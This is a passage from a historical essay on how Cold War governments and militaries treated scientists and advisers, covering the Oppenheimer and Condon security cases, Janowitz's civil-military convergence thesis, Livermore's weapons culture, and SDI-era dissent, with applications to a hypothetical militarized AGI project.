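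The physicist Herbert York had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, which worked on hydrogen bombs, but in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* he later called the committee's opposition basically correct. The constitutional argument concerns who should decide, so York's view doesn't weaken it.

Secrecy weakens that argument somewhat. The debate took place almost entirely among officials with clearances, so voters and most members of Congress had little chance to influence it. The committee had recommended declassifying enough about the Super for the government to explain its policy and how destructive the weapon would be. That would have exposed elected officials to more public scrutiny without giving the scientists a veto.

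### The Oppenheimer hearing

Oppenheimer left the General Advisory Committee in 1952 but remained a consultant to the AEC. In November 1953 William Borden, a former director of the Joint Committee's staff, told the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered that Oppenheimer lose access to secrets while the government investigated. Lewis Strauss, one of the two commissioners who had supported the hydrogen bomb in 1949, was now the AEC's chairman. Its general manager, Kenneth Nichols, had hoped as an Army colonel in 1945 to control scientists who had political ideas. In December, Nichols sent Oppenheimer a letter of charges.

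Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's Communist friends, relatives and political causes before and during the war. The letter also accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb on moral and other grounds, continuing to oppose it after Truman's decision, and discouraging other scientists from working on it. Oppenheimer (1954) wrote in *Oppenheimer Replies* that he had once known little about public affairs, never read a newspaper, and did not vote until 1936.

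A three-member board heard the case from April 12 to May 6, 1954. The AEC's counsel, Roger Robb, questioned Oppenheimer about the committee's confidential 1949 report, using it as evidence against him. Oppenheimer testified that the committee had made clear to the AEC that its opposition could not be permanent and unqualified. Robb then read him the line in the majority annex that the bomb should never be produced. In the exchange printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer conceded that the annex opposed the program itself, not only a crash effort.

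Robb also had evidence unrelated to the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer admitted that in 1943 he had lied to Army security officers about an approach from a friend, Haakon Chevalier, concerning possible contact with the Soviet Union. Teller testified that he considered Oppenheimer loyal but would prefer to see the country's vital interests in other hands. Rabi thought the proceeding was unnecessary because the government could have stopped asking for Oppenheimer's advice: "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him" (edited transcript in Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

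The board voted two to one against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance. The majority, Gordon Gray and Thomas Morgan, found that he was loyal and discreet with secrets, but held against him his conduct on the hydrogen bomb, his associations, his disregard for security rules and a lack of candor. The chemist Ward Evans dissented and warned that the decision would be "a black mark on the escutcheon of our country". On June 29 the AEC voted four to one to withhold the clearance, a day before Oppenheimer's consulting contract expired. Henry Smyth, the only physicist among the commissioners, dissented.

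The AEC's majority based its decision on defects in Oppenheimer's character and on his associations, two of the subjects that the 1946 Act had told the FBI to investigate. It did not rely on his advice about the hydrogen bomb, so it is hard to say how much that advice hurt him, but it probably mattered a great deal. Groves had known about many of the associations when he cleared Oppenheimer in 1943, and the AEC had reviewed them before continuing his clearance in 1947. The most important change since then was that he had opposed a weapon that Strauss and other powerful officials wanted. In 2022 the Secretary of Energy, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the AEC's decision because of flaws in the process.

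### Condon and the effect on other advisers

Condon became director of the National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory, in 1945. On March 1, 1948, J. Parnell Thomas, chairman of the House Committee on Un-American Activities, issued a report calling him "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". Thomas had opposed civilian control of atomic energy and had already attacked Condon for his part in the 1946 Act, as Wang (2001) recounts in *Edward Condon and the Cold War Politics of Loyalty*.

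The committee did not accuse Condon of any specific wrongdoing. Its most serious allegation was that he had been in contact with someone whom a confessed spy had accused of espionage. The committee took this from an FBI letter but left out the next sentence, in which the FBI wrote that there was no evidence linking the contacts to espionage. Scientific societies protested, the AEC granted Condon a clearance, and Truman publicly defended him.

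Condon won that dispute, but the accusations continued. Facing another loyalty review, he left the government in 1951 for a better-paid job at Corning Glass Works. In June 1954 he received clearance for a Navy project there. The Secretary of the Navy revoked the clearance in October, after the *Washington Post* reported it, and Vice President Nixon took credit for the revocation while campaigning. Condon had already been cleared four times, and in December he stopped seeking clearance. New York University then withdrew an offer to chair its physics department, amid rumors that hiring him would cost it federal funds. He found a permanent academic post in 1956 at Washington University, where Arthur Compton, the former head of the Chicago laboratory, had as chancellor hired other scholars accused of disloyalty.

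Both cases show that the government could punish a scientist years after the action that angered officials. Condon needed a clearance even to work for a private company on a Navy contract. Congress also demanded that research fellows swear they were not Communists, even when their work was unclassified. In *The AEC Fellowships*, Szilard criticized prominent educators for accepting this demand.

It is harder to establish that the Oppenheimer case silenced other advisers. The decision caused an outcry among scientists, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, but that doesn't show that their advice became more cautious. An adviser who decided not to object would usually have left no record of it. Wang's account of Condon's career shows why others might have been afraid, but not how many changed what they said.

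Scientists could still win some disputes. In 1953 the Eisenhower administration forced out Condon's successor at the Bureau of Standards, Allen Astin, after the bureau found that a commercial battery additive did not work. Protests from scientists helped restore him by autumn, as Physics Today's *Political currents* describes. But Astin was defending a test result that no military program depended on. Rabi, who had opposed the hydrogen bomb, succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman of the General Advisory Committee in 1952. He kept the post until 1956 despite having testified in Oppenheimer's defense.

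## Janowitz's thesis of converging military and civilian skills, from 1959

While the government was investigating Oppenheimer and Condon, the armed forces were adding many mechanics, clerks and electronics specialists to their own ranks. The sociologist Morris Janowitz, then at the University of Michigan, studied how this was changing military organization. In *Sociology and the Military Establishment* (1959), a bulletin for the American Sociological Society, he argued that the armed forces had for some time been growing more like any large civilian bureaucracy. Technology had enlarged them, made them depend more on civilian society and changed how people inside them worked. He also argued that the demands of combat would always preserve some differences. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military Mission* (1960) reprinted the core of this convergence thesis for military readers, and Janowitz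 expanded it in his book *The Professional Soldier* the same year.

### Six reasons for convergence

Janowitz gave six reasons for the convergence. Modern countries spent a growing share of their income on war and its consequences, which gave the whole population a stake in military policy. Weapons of mass destruction exposed civilians to much the same danger as soldiers, and an army of draftees was bound to take on civilian ways. Deterring wars required military leaders to think about politics and economics. The United States no longer dismantled its forces after each war, which removed an old source of conflict between officers and civilians. The services relied on technicians with a civilian outlook to research and maintain complex weapons. Finally, political leaders needed officers' advice on what new technology meant for strategy, which drew officers into work that had belonged to civilian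 politicians.

Janowitz's point about the need for technicians is the most relevant to a military laboratory. His point about draftees stopped applying to the United States when the draft ended in 1973. His point about advice differs from the others because it describes officers gaining influence over civilian affairs. Civilian ways could spread through the armed forces while the armed forces gained power over civilians, but Janowitz's word "civilianizing" describes only the first change.

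### The occupations of enlisted men

Janowitz supported the thesis with figures on Army enlisted men from a 1955 report for a presidential commission on veterans' pensions. The report divided the men's jobs into one purely military type and several with civilian counterparts, such as clerical work and skilled repair.

| Period | Purely military jobs | Civilian-type jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Civil War | 93.2% | 6.8% |
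| Spanish-American War | 86.6% | 13.4% |
| First World War | 34.1% | 65.9% |
| Second World War | 36.2% | 63.8% |
| Korean War | 33.1% | 66.9% |
| 1954 | 28.8% | 71.2% |

Almost all of the fall came between 1898 and 1918. Nuclear weapons, deterrence and a permanently large military all arrived later, so they can't have caused it. Motor transport and the supply of a mass army are more likely causes. The share then stayed within a few points of one-third until 1954, rising slightly in the Second World War.

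Civilian-type jobs did not always require much training. In the First World War, about a third of enlisted men were service workers or laborers. But skilled work grew. Mechanics and maintenance workers rose from 0.6 percent of enlisted men in the Civil War to 21.5 percent in the First World War, and were 20.3 percent in 1954. Technical, scientific, administrative and clerical jobs together rose from under 1 percent in the Civil War to about 32 percent in 1954.

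These figures cover only the Army and leave out its officers. Janowitz was sure that purely military jobs were rarer still in the Navy and Air Force, but he gave no numbers. A bigger limitation is that the categories describe only tasks. An Army cook and a hotel cook do the same kind of work, but only the Army cook can be court-martialed for refusing to do it. The table doesn't show whether soldiers thought like civilians, whether they could find similar work after leaving, or who made the decisions where they served.

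Specialization also changed the distribution of ranks. The traditional army was a pyramid, with privates doing much the same job at the bottom and fewer people at each level above. By the 1950s it was closer to a diamond. In a typical bomb squadron at the end of the Korean War, only 1.5 percent of the enlisted men held the lowest grade, while more than half were airmen first or second class. An entire infantry regiment had three master sergeants in 1939, but a single company had five in 1955. Many people now held their rank because of what they knew and had few or no subordinates. Janowitz concluded that military authority had come to involve less of seniors giving orders to juniors and more coordination among specialists in the middle.

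### The commander who cannot judge the work

A military staff officer advises a commander on a subject such as supply or maintenance, and only the commander gives orders. Janowitz thought this arrangement might have worked while weapons changed slowly. By the 1950s, commanders did not know enough to supervise their technical subordinates or assess their performance, but were still responsible for the results. The services tried to help with more schooling, rotation through different posts and courses in administration. Commanders also let staff officers supervise technical work in lower units, although the formal rules gave those officers no authority to do so.

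Suppose a maintenance specialist at an air base finds that one squadron is servicing its engines badly. If the specialist tells the mechanics what to do, the squadron commander can object that an adviser is giving orders, but if the specialist stays out of it, the base commander can object that the adviser isn't helping. The squadron commander must either accept the interference and lose some authority or refuse it and judge the engines without the necessary knowledge.

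Samuel Stouffer, Andrew Henry and Edgar Borgatta surveyed 2,500 Air Force officers about such cases. They asked when a staff officer at a higher headquarters should deal unofficially with a staff officer lower down, instead of sending the problem through the commanders. Janowitz reports the shares who favored the unofficial channel:

| Type of problem | First occurrence | Repeated occurrence |
|---|---|---|
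| Maintenance or supply | 77% | 35% |
| Seriously affecting the primary mission | 31% | 15% |

Regular officers were the least willing to go around commanders and reservists serving involuntarily the most, but the differences were small. Janowitz took this as evidence that the strain came from putting complex skills into an old hierarchy and affected officers of every kind.

The differences between situations were much larger. Most officers would let specialists settle a new, routine problem among themselves, but wanted commanders involved if the problem kept recurring or threatened the mission. The survey recorded opinions about hypothetical cases, and officers may have been more flexible in practice. If they acted as they answered, specialists had the most informal influence on low-stakes problems.

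### Orders with reasons

Janowitz also described a change in how officers got people to obey, from "domination" to "manipulation". Under domination, a superior gives explicit instructions without explaining their purpose and threatens punishment. Under manipulation, the superior gives reasons, appeals to the group's goals and relies more on rewards, although the group can still exclude someone who won't cooperate. Janowitz knew that many people found the word "manipulation" morally objectionable, but he thought any analysis of modern institutions needed the concept.

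The military had practical reasons for this shift. More powerful weapons forced troops to spread out, so officers could not supervise them constantly, and members of air and submarine crews depended on one another's competence. Donald Campbell and Thelma McCormack had expected a year of Air Force training to make cadets more authoritarian, but the cadets' scores on a standard test of authoritarian attitudes fell. Janowitz thought the researchers should have foreseen this, because flight training taught crews to depend on one another to survive.

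The milder discipline did not make an army liberal. One of Janowitz's examples is the German army of the Second World War, which combined strong group loyalty and manipulative leadership with severe repression of political dissent. He also objected to calling the new style "democratic authority", because democracy involves political processes such as contested elections.

Feynman's lecture to the soldiers who ran the calculating machines at Los Alamos is a good example of manipulation in this neutral sense, because the soldiers worked harder once they knew what the work was for. Explaining an order can give people the knowledge to object to it, but it can also make them no longer want to object.

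### *The Professional Soldier*

In his 1960 book, Janowitz turned from the military as an organization to its career officers. *The Concept of Military Professionalism* (Harries-Jenkins, 1990) describes the book's five working hypotheses as an attempt to explain changes in the American military's political behavior.

Janowitz hypothesized that military authority was shifting from domination toward persuasion and group agreement, and that the difference in skills between military and civilian elites was narrowing. He also proposed that the services were recruiting officers from a wider range of social backgrounds, and that officers with conventional careers usually filled the senior ranks, while the few most influential leaders had often followed unusual paths. His last hypothesis was that the armed forces' growth into a huge managerial enterprise with political responsibilities was straining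 officers' traditional self-image and idea of honor.

Janowitz distinguished three types of officer. *The Military Profession, Professional Mastery and Military Thinking*, an essay published by the Australian Army Research Centre, describes the heroic leader as an authoritarian warrior who values honor and tradition. The military manager is more pragmatic, consults others when time permits and balances the immediate mission against longer-term goals. The military technologist is a specialist who wants above all to master a technical field and may need "modification of their skills and outlook" to reach high office. These are ideal types, so a real officer can combine them. Janowitz thought the armed forces needed all three, in proportions that varied with rank.

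Groves, an Army engineer who had overseen the construction of the Pentagon, was closer to Janowitz's manager than to his heroic leader. Yet he tried to have Szilard interned. An officer can be very good at organizing technical work and still have little patience for dissent from the technical staff.

### Three limits, and a laboratory that never fights

Janowitz gave three reasons why convergence would remain incomplete, all of them tied to combat, because he held that "military mission is the key to military organization." First, the services would still need conventional units for limited wars and for whatever followed a first nuclear exchange, and the people in those units would have to accept military authority and keep fighting. Second, a threat of violence would deter only if the force making it was ready to fight. Third, the services' ideal remained the strategic commander, and they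 would go on admiring engineers without taking them as a professional model, since combat demanded a "fighter" spirit.

None of the three applies directly to a laboratory. Engineers training an AI model don't have to hold a position under fire. An enemy would fear the finished system even if civilians had built it. Los Alamos produced the bomb even though its leading scientists stayed civilians, which is fairly strong evidence that a weapons laboratory can succeed without full military discipline. If combat is what stops convergence, a laboratory could become more civilian than almost any other part of the armed forces.

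Combat could still matter indirectly. Groves and Conant had cited danger and security to justify commissions, and a general could make the same argument about a data center that an enemy might sabotage or bomb. Staff might also operate the model they built. Engineers who used it to break into an enemy's networks during a war would be doing something close to fighting, and Janowitz's limits would apply more strongly to them.

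The general's background matters too. Janowitz wrote that past combat and preparation for future combat affect the entire military organization, including the parts far from any battlefield. An officer from a service that honors combat command may expect prompt obedience from a research group even if the research doesn't need it, as Bacher and Rabi had feared in 1943.

### Retired servicemen and the civilian job market

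If military and civilian work were converging, people who left the services should have found similar civilian jobs fairly easily. *The convergence of military and civilian occupational structures* (Biderman and Sharp, 1968) examined the thesis through studies of retired servicemen's employment. *The Employment of Retired Military Personnel* (Sharp and Biderman, 1966), an earlier report for the Department of Labor, gave detailed results. It followed a group of officers and enlisted men who retired in May 1964, most of them in their forties, and reanalyzed an earlier Defense Department survey.

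Six to eight months after retiring, 71 percent of the officers and 76 percent of the enlisted men had jobs, but fewer than half of those working were in occupations comparable to their military ones. Even in electronics and medical specialties, where skills should have transferred well, no more than a third to a half found work in their field. Formal education helped more than any particular military skill. Officers without a college degree had trouble getting professional and senior business jobs, whatever they had done in the service.

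Sharp and Biderman found a stronger resemblance in how military and civilian employers treated people. Both rewarded educational credentials, and civilian employers sometimes took high military rank as a sign of a successful personality. Most military retirees wanted to work for a large bureaucracy, with the federal government as their first choice. They cared about the chance of advancement, and few cared as much about independence or freedom from supervision.

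These results weaken any simple reading of Janowitz's occupational table, since a man could spend years in a civilian-type job in the Army and then not get the civilian equivalent. The skills may still have been similar, because airline seniority rules kept many former military aviators out of flying jobs, and some technicians preferred other work. More recently, *The Recent Occupation and Industry Employment Patterns of American Veterans* found veterans overrepresented in civilian occupations that resemble technical military functions. This fits with skills being transferable, but people with technical interests may also choose such work both in the military and after it.

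All of this research is about people who left the armed forces, but a militarized AGI project would mostly bring civilians in. A retired sergeant's difficulty in finding electronics work is therefore weak evidence of how a civilian engineer would react to working under a general.

### A calling, a job, and a change of direction

The sociologist Charles Moskos thought convergence was a poor measure because civilian organizations were changing too. In the 1970s, for example, companies were adopting new ideas about human relations at work. According to *The Trend Toward Rationalization and the Military Profession* (Cone, 1987), Moskos proposed two fixed types for comparison, the institution and the occupation. Members of an institution follow a calling, accept duties beyond self-interest and receive part of their reward in benefits and esteem. Members of an occupation work for market pay and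 put their own interests ahead of the organization's.

Moskos argued that the American military was changing from an institution to an occupation, especially after volunteers replaced draftees in 1973. His evidence included higher cash pay, more soldiers living off base and more taking grievances to court.

Several researchers tested whether the two outlooks exclude each other. One team surveyed 10,687 Air Force personnel, from airmen to colonels, and found both outlooks at every grade. A person could score high on both or low on both. Studies of American and Canadian soldiers also found mixed attitudes, and in Canada senior and more experienced members of combat units leaned further toward the institutional side. The sociologist John Sibley Butler objected that these surveys did not test Moskos's claim directly, because Moskos was describing changes in rules and pay, while the surveys measured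 opinions. Cone reports this objection and agrees that there was little structural evidence.

The surveys are still useful for thinking about technical staff. People can regard their work as a calling and still compare their pay with what other employers offer. High salaries are therefore not evidence that engineers lack commitment to a project, and even strongly committed engineers may leave.

Moskos and others also suggested that convergence might affect only part of the military. Combat units would keep their traditional outlook while technical and support units became more civilian. This "plural" military fits well with the limits Janowitz placed on convergence. A research laboratory would belong at its civilian end, though the laboratory's commander might not.

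Convergence can also reverse. In *Fort Apache or Executive Suite* (1978), Vought and Binkley traced the Army's swing between Janowitz's ideas and those of the political scientist Samuel Huntington. Huntington wanted officers to be politically neutral experts in the use of force, with different values from a more liberal society, while Janowitz wanted them to share more with civilians and to understand the political effects of their actions.

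In the 1960s the Army seemed to be moving in Janowitz's direction. The Command and General Staff College, its school for mid-career officers, increased its teaching on counterinsurgency from 26 hours in 1962–63 to 88 hours in 1966–67. After Vietnam, many officers concluded that the Army should leave such political work alone and return to fighting. General Fred Weyand, the Army's chief of staff, said so publicly in 1976. Vought and Binkley, both Army officers, thought this was a mistake. They also wrote that the military had great faith in technology, so relying on advanced technology had not kept officers' outlook close to that of civilians.

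### The garrison state

The political scientist Harold Lasswell had described a much darker kind of convergence in *The Garrison State* (1941). He imagined a world of constant military danger in which soldiers, whom he called specialists on violence, became the most powerful group in society. To run an industrial country, they would have to learn the skills of civilian managers, including managing factories, administering large organizations and persuading the public, and they would use those skills for military rule. Everyone would have a duty to work, and democratic institutions would survive mainly for show. Lasswell offered this as a possible future that people could still prevent.

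Janowitz admired Lasswell as one of the few scholars who had consistently studied how military organization changes society. Both expected officers to learn many of the same skills, but Janowitz assumed that elected civilians would stay in charge. The two accounts are closest where Janowitz describes officers entering areas once reserved for politicians. His occupational figures could not show how likely civilians were to stay in charge, because an army of skilled managers would look much the same whether or not they did.

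Congress's decision to put atomic energy under a civilian commission offered some support for Janowitz's assumption. But scientists can also lose their independence to a security system that civilians run. Elected politicians and civilian officials had driven the loyalty investigations of scientists, and Lasswell's emphasis on soldiers can distract from this.

A garrison state would need its scientists and might treat them very well. It would absorb them on a national scale, giving them rank, money and good laboratories but no say in how the rulers used their work.

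### From the SED to an AGI project

The soldiers of the Special Engineer Detachment (SED) had the same skills as the civilians they worked with at Los Alamos but, unlike them, could not resign. Military and civilian life also each became more like the other when the Army dropped the SED's drill and drafted young scientists into the unit. A count of occupations like Janowitz's would not have shown either change, because everyone's job stayed the same.

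Janowitz wrote about the armed forces of the 1950s, so applying his thesis to a militarized AGI project is an inference. Convergence there would probably make civilians easier to replace. If the Army trained or recruited enough officers who could do machine learning research, the civilian engineers would lose much of their leverage. A few leading researchers might remain irreplaceable, as Bacher was in 1943, but the Army would need far fewer uniformed experts to cover routine engineering.

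Officers and civilian scientists with the same training might also be rivals. *The Professions of Soldiers* (2016), a political science dissertation, proposes that professions compete to be recognized as the experts on a military task, and that a profession with a significant comparative advantage wins that recognition. Officers who learned AI engineering might challenge the civilian staff's claim to be the experts on whether a model is safe. Expertise would not guarantee either group much influence over policy. *Power, Expertise and the Military Profession* (Huntington, 1963) attributes officers' growing need for skill to new technology, but attributes their new role in making national policy to the strategy of deterrence, which also required new methods of civilian control.

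The strain between staff and command works in the engineers' favor. A general who can't evaluate a model's safety tests has to rely on people who can, and has reason to fear being blamed for ignoring a warning that proves right. The engineers' warnings would therefore carry some weight even without a threat to resign. But the general could also ask other specialists for a more convenient answer, as officials who wanted a hydrogen bomb could turn to Teller. If commanders behaved like the Air Force officers in the survey, they would also return the most serious problems to the formal chain of command. A technical team could then have great freedom to choose its methods and software but little say in whether to deploy the model.

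A general with some of the military manager's habits would probably consult the team anyway. This would give the team an official way to object and let the general hear about problems sooner. But regular meetings could also make people feel responsible for decisions they had not been able to change, which would ease their absorption into the military. A plan that the general dropped or delayed after the team opposed it would be much stronger evidence of the team's influence than the tone of the meetings.

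The direction of convergence would be easier to see in rules than in skills. A general who let civilian engineers take safety concerns to outside reviewers would be accepting a civilian practice, while engineers who could no longer discuss a failed test with colleagues in the next room would be following a military one. The US Army's commissioning of several technology executives as reserve officers in 2025 fits either description, because it brought civilian expertise into the Army and also put people with influence over civilian companies into its chain of command.

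## Weapons scientists and advisers in the later Cold War, 1954 to 1991

By the mid-1950s the scientists who designed American nuclear weapons no longer answered to a general. They worked at two laboratories, Los Alamos and a newer one at Livermore, California, which opened in 1952 after Ernest Lawrence and Edward Teller campaigned for it. The government owned both, the University of California ran them under contract, and the staff were civilians with security clearances who were free to quit.

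### The contractor-run laboratory

The university had tried to give up Los Alamos after the war, and in 1947 its negotiator, Robert Underhill, told the laboratory's director that the arrangement was in its last year. Seidel recounts that the university stayed because Lawrence wanted the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to pay for a new particle accelerator at Berkeley. Lawrence persuaded Underhill to accept easier terms if the AEC took all but nominal responsibility for Los Alamos. Underhill wanted everyone concerned to understand that the university was "simply lending a name".

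Eight professors examined the results four decades later in the University of California Academic Senate's *Report of the Special Committee of the Academic Senate* (1989). The two laboratories then had about 16,000 staff, all formally university employees, and spent more than three-quarters of their budgets on military programs. The Department of Energy, the AEC's eventual successor, had to approve the salaries of some 3,500 of them and settled the laboratories' programs with their directors. The university's president, David Gardner, told the committee it was inconceivable that the university should advise the government on one weapons system versus another. In 1978 another university committee had proposed a board of overseers, but the department opposed it. One of the department's assistant secretaries wrote in 1981 that a weapons contractor should carry out its responsibilities and not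 "subject them to the crucible of public debate".

An employee dismissed by Livermore could appeal to an independent hearing officer, whose decision was binding, but at Los Alamos the director made the final decision. Staff did not have tenure and could not choose their assignments as professors could. In 1992 the Department of Energy introduced independent fact-finding and hearings, its first formal procedures for protecting contractors' employees who complained.

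All the staff who met the professors favored the arrangement, and many thought the university kept the department from "reaching in". They had asked to meet the professors, so they may not have been typical. The professors worried less about individuals being silenced than about an "institutional mind-set" in favor of new weapons. William Frazer, a senior vice president of the university, told them that the laboratories were "inherently not going to give a balanced view". Six of the eight professors wanted the university to withdraw gradually, but it kept both contracts into the 2000s.

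### Gusterson's fieldwork at Livermore

The best evidence that weapons scientists were absorbed comes from the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson. *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists* (Dreifus, 2002) reports that he began studying them in 1984. He had been an antinuclear activist and became curious after debating a Livermore scientist and finding he liked him. *Inside the Bomb Factory* (MIT Technology Review, 1997) describes the two and a half years of fieldwork at Livermore behind his book *Nuclear Rites* (1996). He could not observe classified work without a clearance, so he learned about it mainly from interviews and from living among the people who did it.

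Critics of the laboratories often assumed that their staff avoided moral questions. The Los Alamos Study Group, an antinuclear organization, has reproduced passages from the book that mention two such critics. Donald King, an administrator who quit and joined the antinuclear movement, thought that most employees came because they needed work and had thought little about morality. Debra Rosenthal, who wrote about the weapons laboratories Los Alamos and Sandia, said that people there never talked about ethics.

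Gusterson disagreed, finding that the scientists did have an ethical position, which most had learned on the job. Recruits came for interesting physics, good equipment or a secure salary. Older colleagues taught them to think of a nuclear weapon as something built so that nobody will ever use it. A scientist who accepted this could regard careful weapons design as a contribution to peace and the antinuclear protesters outside as well-meaning but mistaken.

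Secrecy helped form this outlook. New scientists waited while investigators looked into their private lives, then learned what they could not tell their families. Gusterson (1996), in *Working with Secrets*, calls the practice of secrecy "an anvil" on which these scientists forged a new identity. He adds that the laboratory applied its rules unevenly and that scientists interpreted them differently. Groves had used secrecy to limit what people knew, but at Livermore it also set the people who kept the secrets apart as a group, even when the rules were loose.

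Nuclear tests did the same for the designers. In the late 1980s the two laboratories ran a little over a dozen a year. A designer predicted how a device would behave, spent months or years preparing it, and then learned from the explosion whether the prediction was right. Gusterson compares the tests to rites of passage. A successful test raised the designer's standing and gave everyone involved the experience of controlling the weapon, which made it easier to trust that deterrence would work too. This may help explain why the scientists, to Gusterson's surprise, did not fear the weapons they made, as MIT News reported.

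Gusterson's fieldwork shows how absorption could work in a laboratory that people were free to leave, but not how often it happened. People who found weapons work unacceptable probably never applied, so the staff may have been unusually receptive from the start. Gusterson also relied largely on their memories of how their views had formed. Yet three-quarters of them were active Christians, some of whom suffered when local churches attacked the laboratory in the 1980s, and an unexpected number were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War. This makes it harder to explain their acceptance of the work by their politics alone. It also suggests that absorption was narrow, since a physicist could design warheads while opposing the President on almost everything else.

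*Nuclear Rites* ends with comments from nine of the people in it, including laboratory workers and activists, according to a 1998 review on Danny Reviews. The comments let them dispute the book's interpretation, but they don't show whether the one laboratory it studied was typical of the others.

### Roy Woodruff and the X-ray laser

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a defense against nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". Livermore was working on one possible weapon for it, the X-ray laser. Hecht explains in *The History of the X-ray Laser* that a nuclear bomb would explode in space and power a set of thin rods, each aimed at a different enemy missile.

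Roy Woodruff was the Livermore manager responsible for the program. His dispute with Teller is unusually well documented because a congressman asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits programs for Congress, to investigate. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) describes the letters in the dispute one by one.

In December 1983 Teller wrote to Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, that the X-ray laser was ready for engineering. Woodruff drafted a correction saying that basic physics questions remained. Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that he not send it, because Keyworth was a physicist and knew Teller as a "technical optimist". A year later Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the government's chief arms negotiator, about a more powerful version. He said that a single device the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet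 land-based missile force. This version existed mainly in theory. Woodruff drafted a reply that judged such a weapon "Not impossible, but very unlikely." Batzel had no quarrel with the physics but objected that Woodruff had also discussed funding, which was supposed to go through the Department of Energy, and this letter was not sent either.

Woodruff was still able to meet Keyworth briefly and spend about two hours with Nitze going through Teller's letter. But he left Nitze nothing in writing, and he couldn't get a meeting with William Casey, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency, whom Teller's colleague Lowell Wood had already briefed. Woodruff gave up his post in October 1985. He later explained that by staying he had lent his credibility to Teller's and Wood's claims. He remained at the laboratory in a junior position and filed a grievance with the university. A group of scientists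 who mostly opposed SDI made the grievance public in October 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987).

GAO found that Livermore's official statements, including some of Woodruff's own, resembled most of those he objected to, which weakens the contrast between him and the two men he accused of overselling the program. He had criticized Teller for claiming "essentially quantitative agreement" between a test and three predictions. Weeks later he told Keyworth and other officials that two of the three were in "excellent quantitative agreement". Scientists who knew the program disagreed about whether Teller's statements were accurate, and GAO did not try to decide. GAO refused Representative Pete Stark's request for a retraction, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989). The findings fit the professors' worry about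 the laboratories' mind-set, since even the program's internal critic wrote optimistically when he reported to its sponsors.

It is hard to find a decision that Woodruff changed. By January 1987, before his complaint became public, the X-ray laser was already losing favor, which Physics Today's *SDI* attributed at the time to budget cuts. Energy Secretary John Herrington later said at Livermore that he sided with Teller and that scientists should fight out such disputes "inside the lab". By then Woodruff headed the laboratory's research on verifying arms treaties. He had put his house up for sale in case his position became untenable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*.

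The program continued after Peter Hagelstein, the laser's principal designer, left. The Scientist's *So They Say* describes how he sold his house, called the laboratory to say that he had the flu, and went into hiding.

### Advisers in the White House and the Pentagon

Scientists on advisory panels had other jobs to return to, so losing a government post did them less harm. The most senior panel was the President's Science Advisory Committee, which President Eisenhower brought into the White House in 1957 after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. George Kistiakowsky, who had once threatened to resign over the treatment of soldiers at Los Alamos, became its chairman in 1959. Eisenhower wanted advice from outside the Pentagon and the AEC, and the committee helped him pursue negotiations on a nuclear test ban, which both agencies opposed.

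President Nixon valued such advice less. In 1969 current and former members of the committee testified against his plan for missile defenses. Another member, the physicist Richard Garwin, led a confidential review that opposed government funding for a supersonic airliner, and in 1970 he argued against the airliner before Congress, which ended the funding in 1971. After his reelection, Nixon abolished the committee and the White House science office in 1973. He was also cutting other White House staff, so the public disagreements may not have been the only reason, but they had made it easier for him to give up the committee. Congress restored a science office in 1976.

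JASON, a group of mostly academic physicists, has advised the Pentagon since 1960, largely through secret summer studies. In 1966 it concluded that bombing North Vietnam had no measurable effect on the North's ability to support the war in the South. As an alternative, it proposed a barrier of electronic sensors and mines across the supply routes. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, who was already losing faith in the bombing, ordered the barrier. The bombing continued, and the Air Force used the sensors to find targets in Laos. JASON's criticism had reached McNamara, but the study's most tangible result was a new way to fight the war. Kistiakowsky, who had taken part in the study, stopped advising the Pentagon in 1968 in protest against the war.

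David Parnas publicly resigned on June 28, 1985, from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative office on the computers that would manage a missile defense. The office was paying the panel's nine scientists $1,000 a day, according to The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985). Parnas had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years and had never opposed weapons research. With his resignation he submitted eight short essays, which were published in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

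Parnas began by contrasting software with older kinds of engineering. Engineers can describe most traditional machines with continuous mathematical functions, in which a small change in input causes only a small change in output. This lets them rule out surprises. A large program has an enormous number of states and little repetition, and a tiny change can make it behave unexpectedly. Nobody can test every state, so in practice programmers make software reliable by using it and fixing what goes wrong.

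The programmers of a missile defense would have to make assumptions about warheads and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of the attack. The software would run on a network that the attack might partly destroy. Nobody could test the software under realistic conditions, and the battle would be over before anyone could correct a mistake. Parnas concluded that the United States could never have confidence that the system would work, so nuclear weapons would remain a threat.

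Other computer scientists disagreed. McCarthy (1985), a pioneer of artificial intelligence at Stanford, wrote that the critics were "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against SDI. The panel carried on without Parnas. Its final report, the Eastport report, concluded that the software was feasible if designers chose a more decentralized system. Two of its members, Cohen and Seitz, accused Parnas of a crusade in *Star Wars Software*. They said that national policy had been outside their task, and both sides claimed to be discussing only engineering.

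That December, Parnas told a congressional committee that the country could not trust such a system (Gordon, 1985, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*). In 1986 a panel of leading programmers also judged it virtually impossible to make the software error-free, according to Physics Today. Parnas had helped make software a central objection to SDI, but the office found other advisers and the program continued.

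### The pledge against SDI money

Officials of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) wanted university researchers' names as well as their work. In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois started petitions, which soon merged. Signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". In the text, which the American Physical Society has reproduced, they called the program "ill conceived and dangerous" and said that participation by prestigious institutions would help it win support in Congress.

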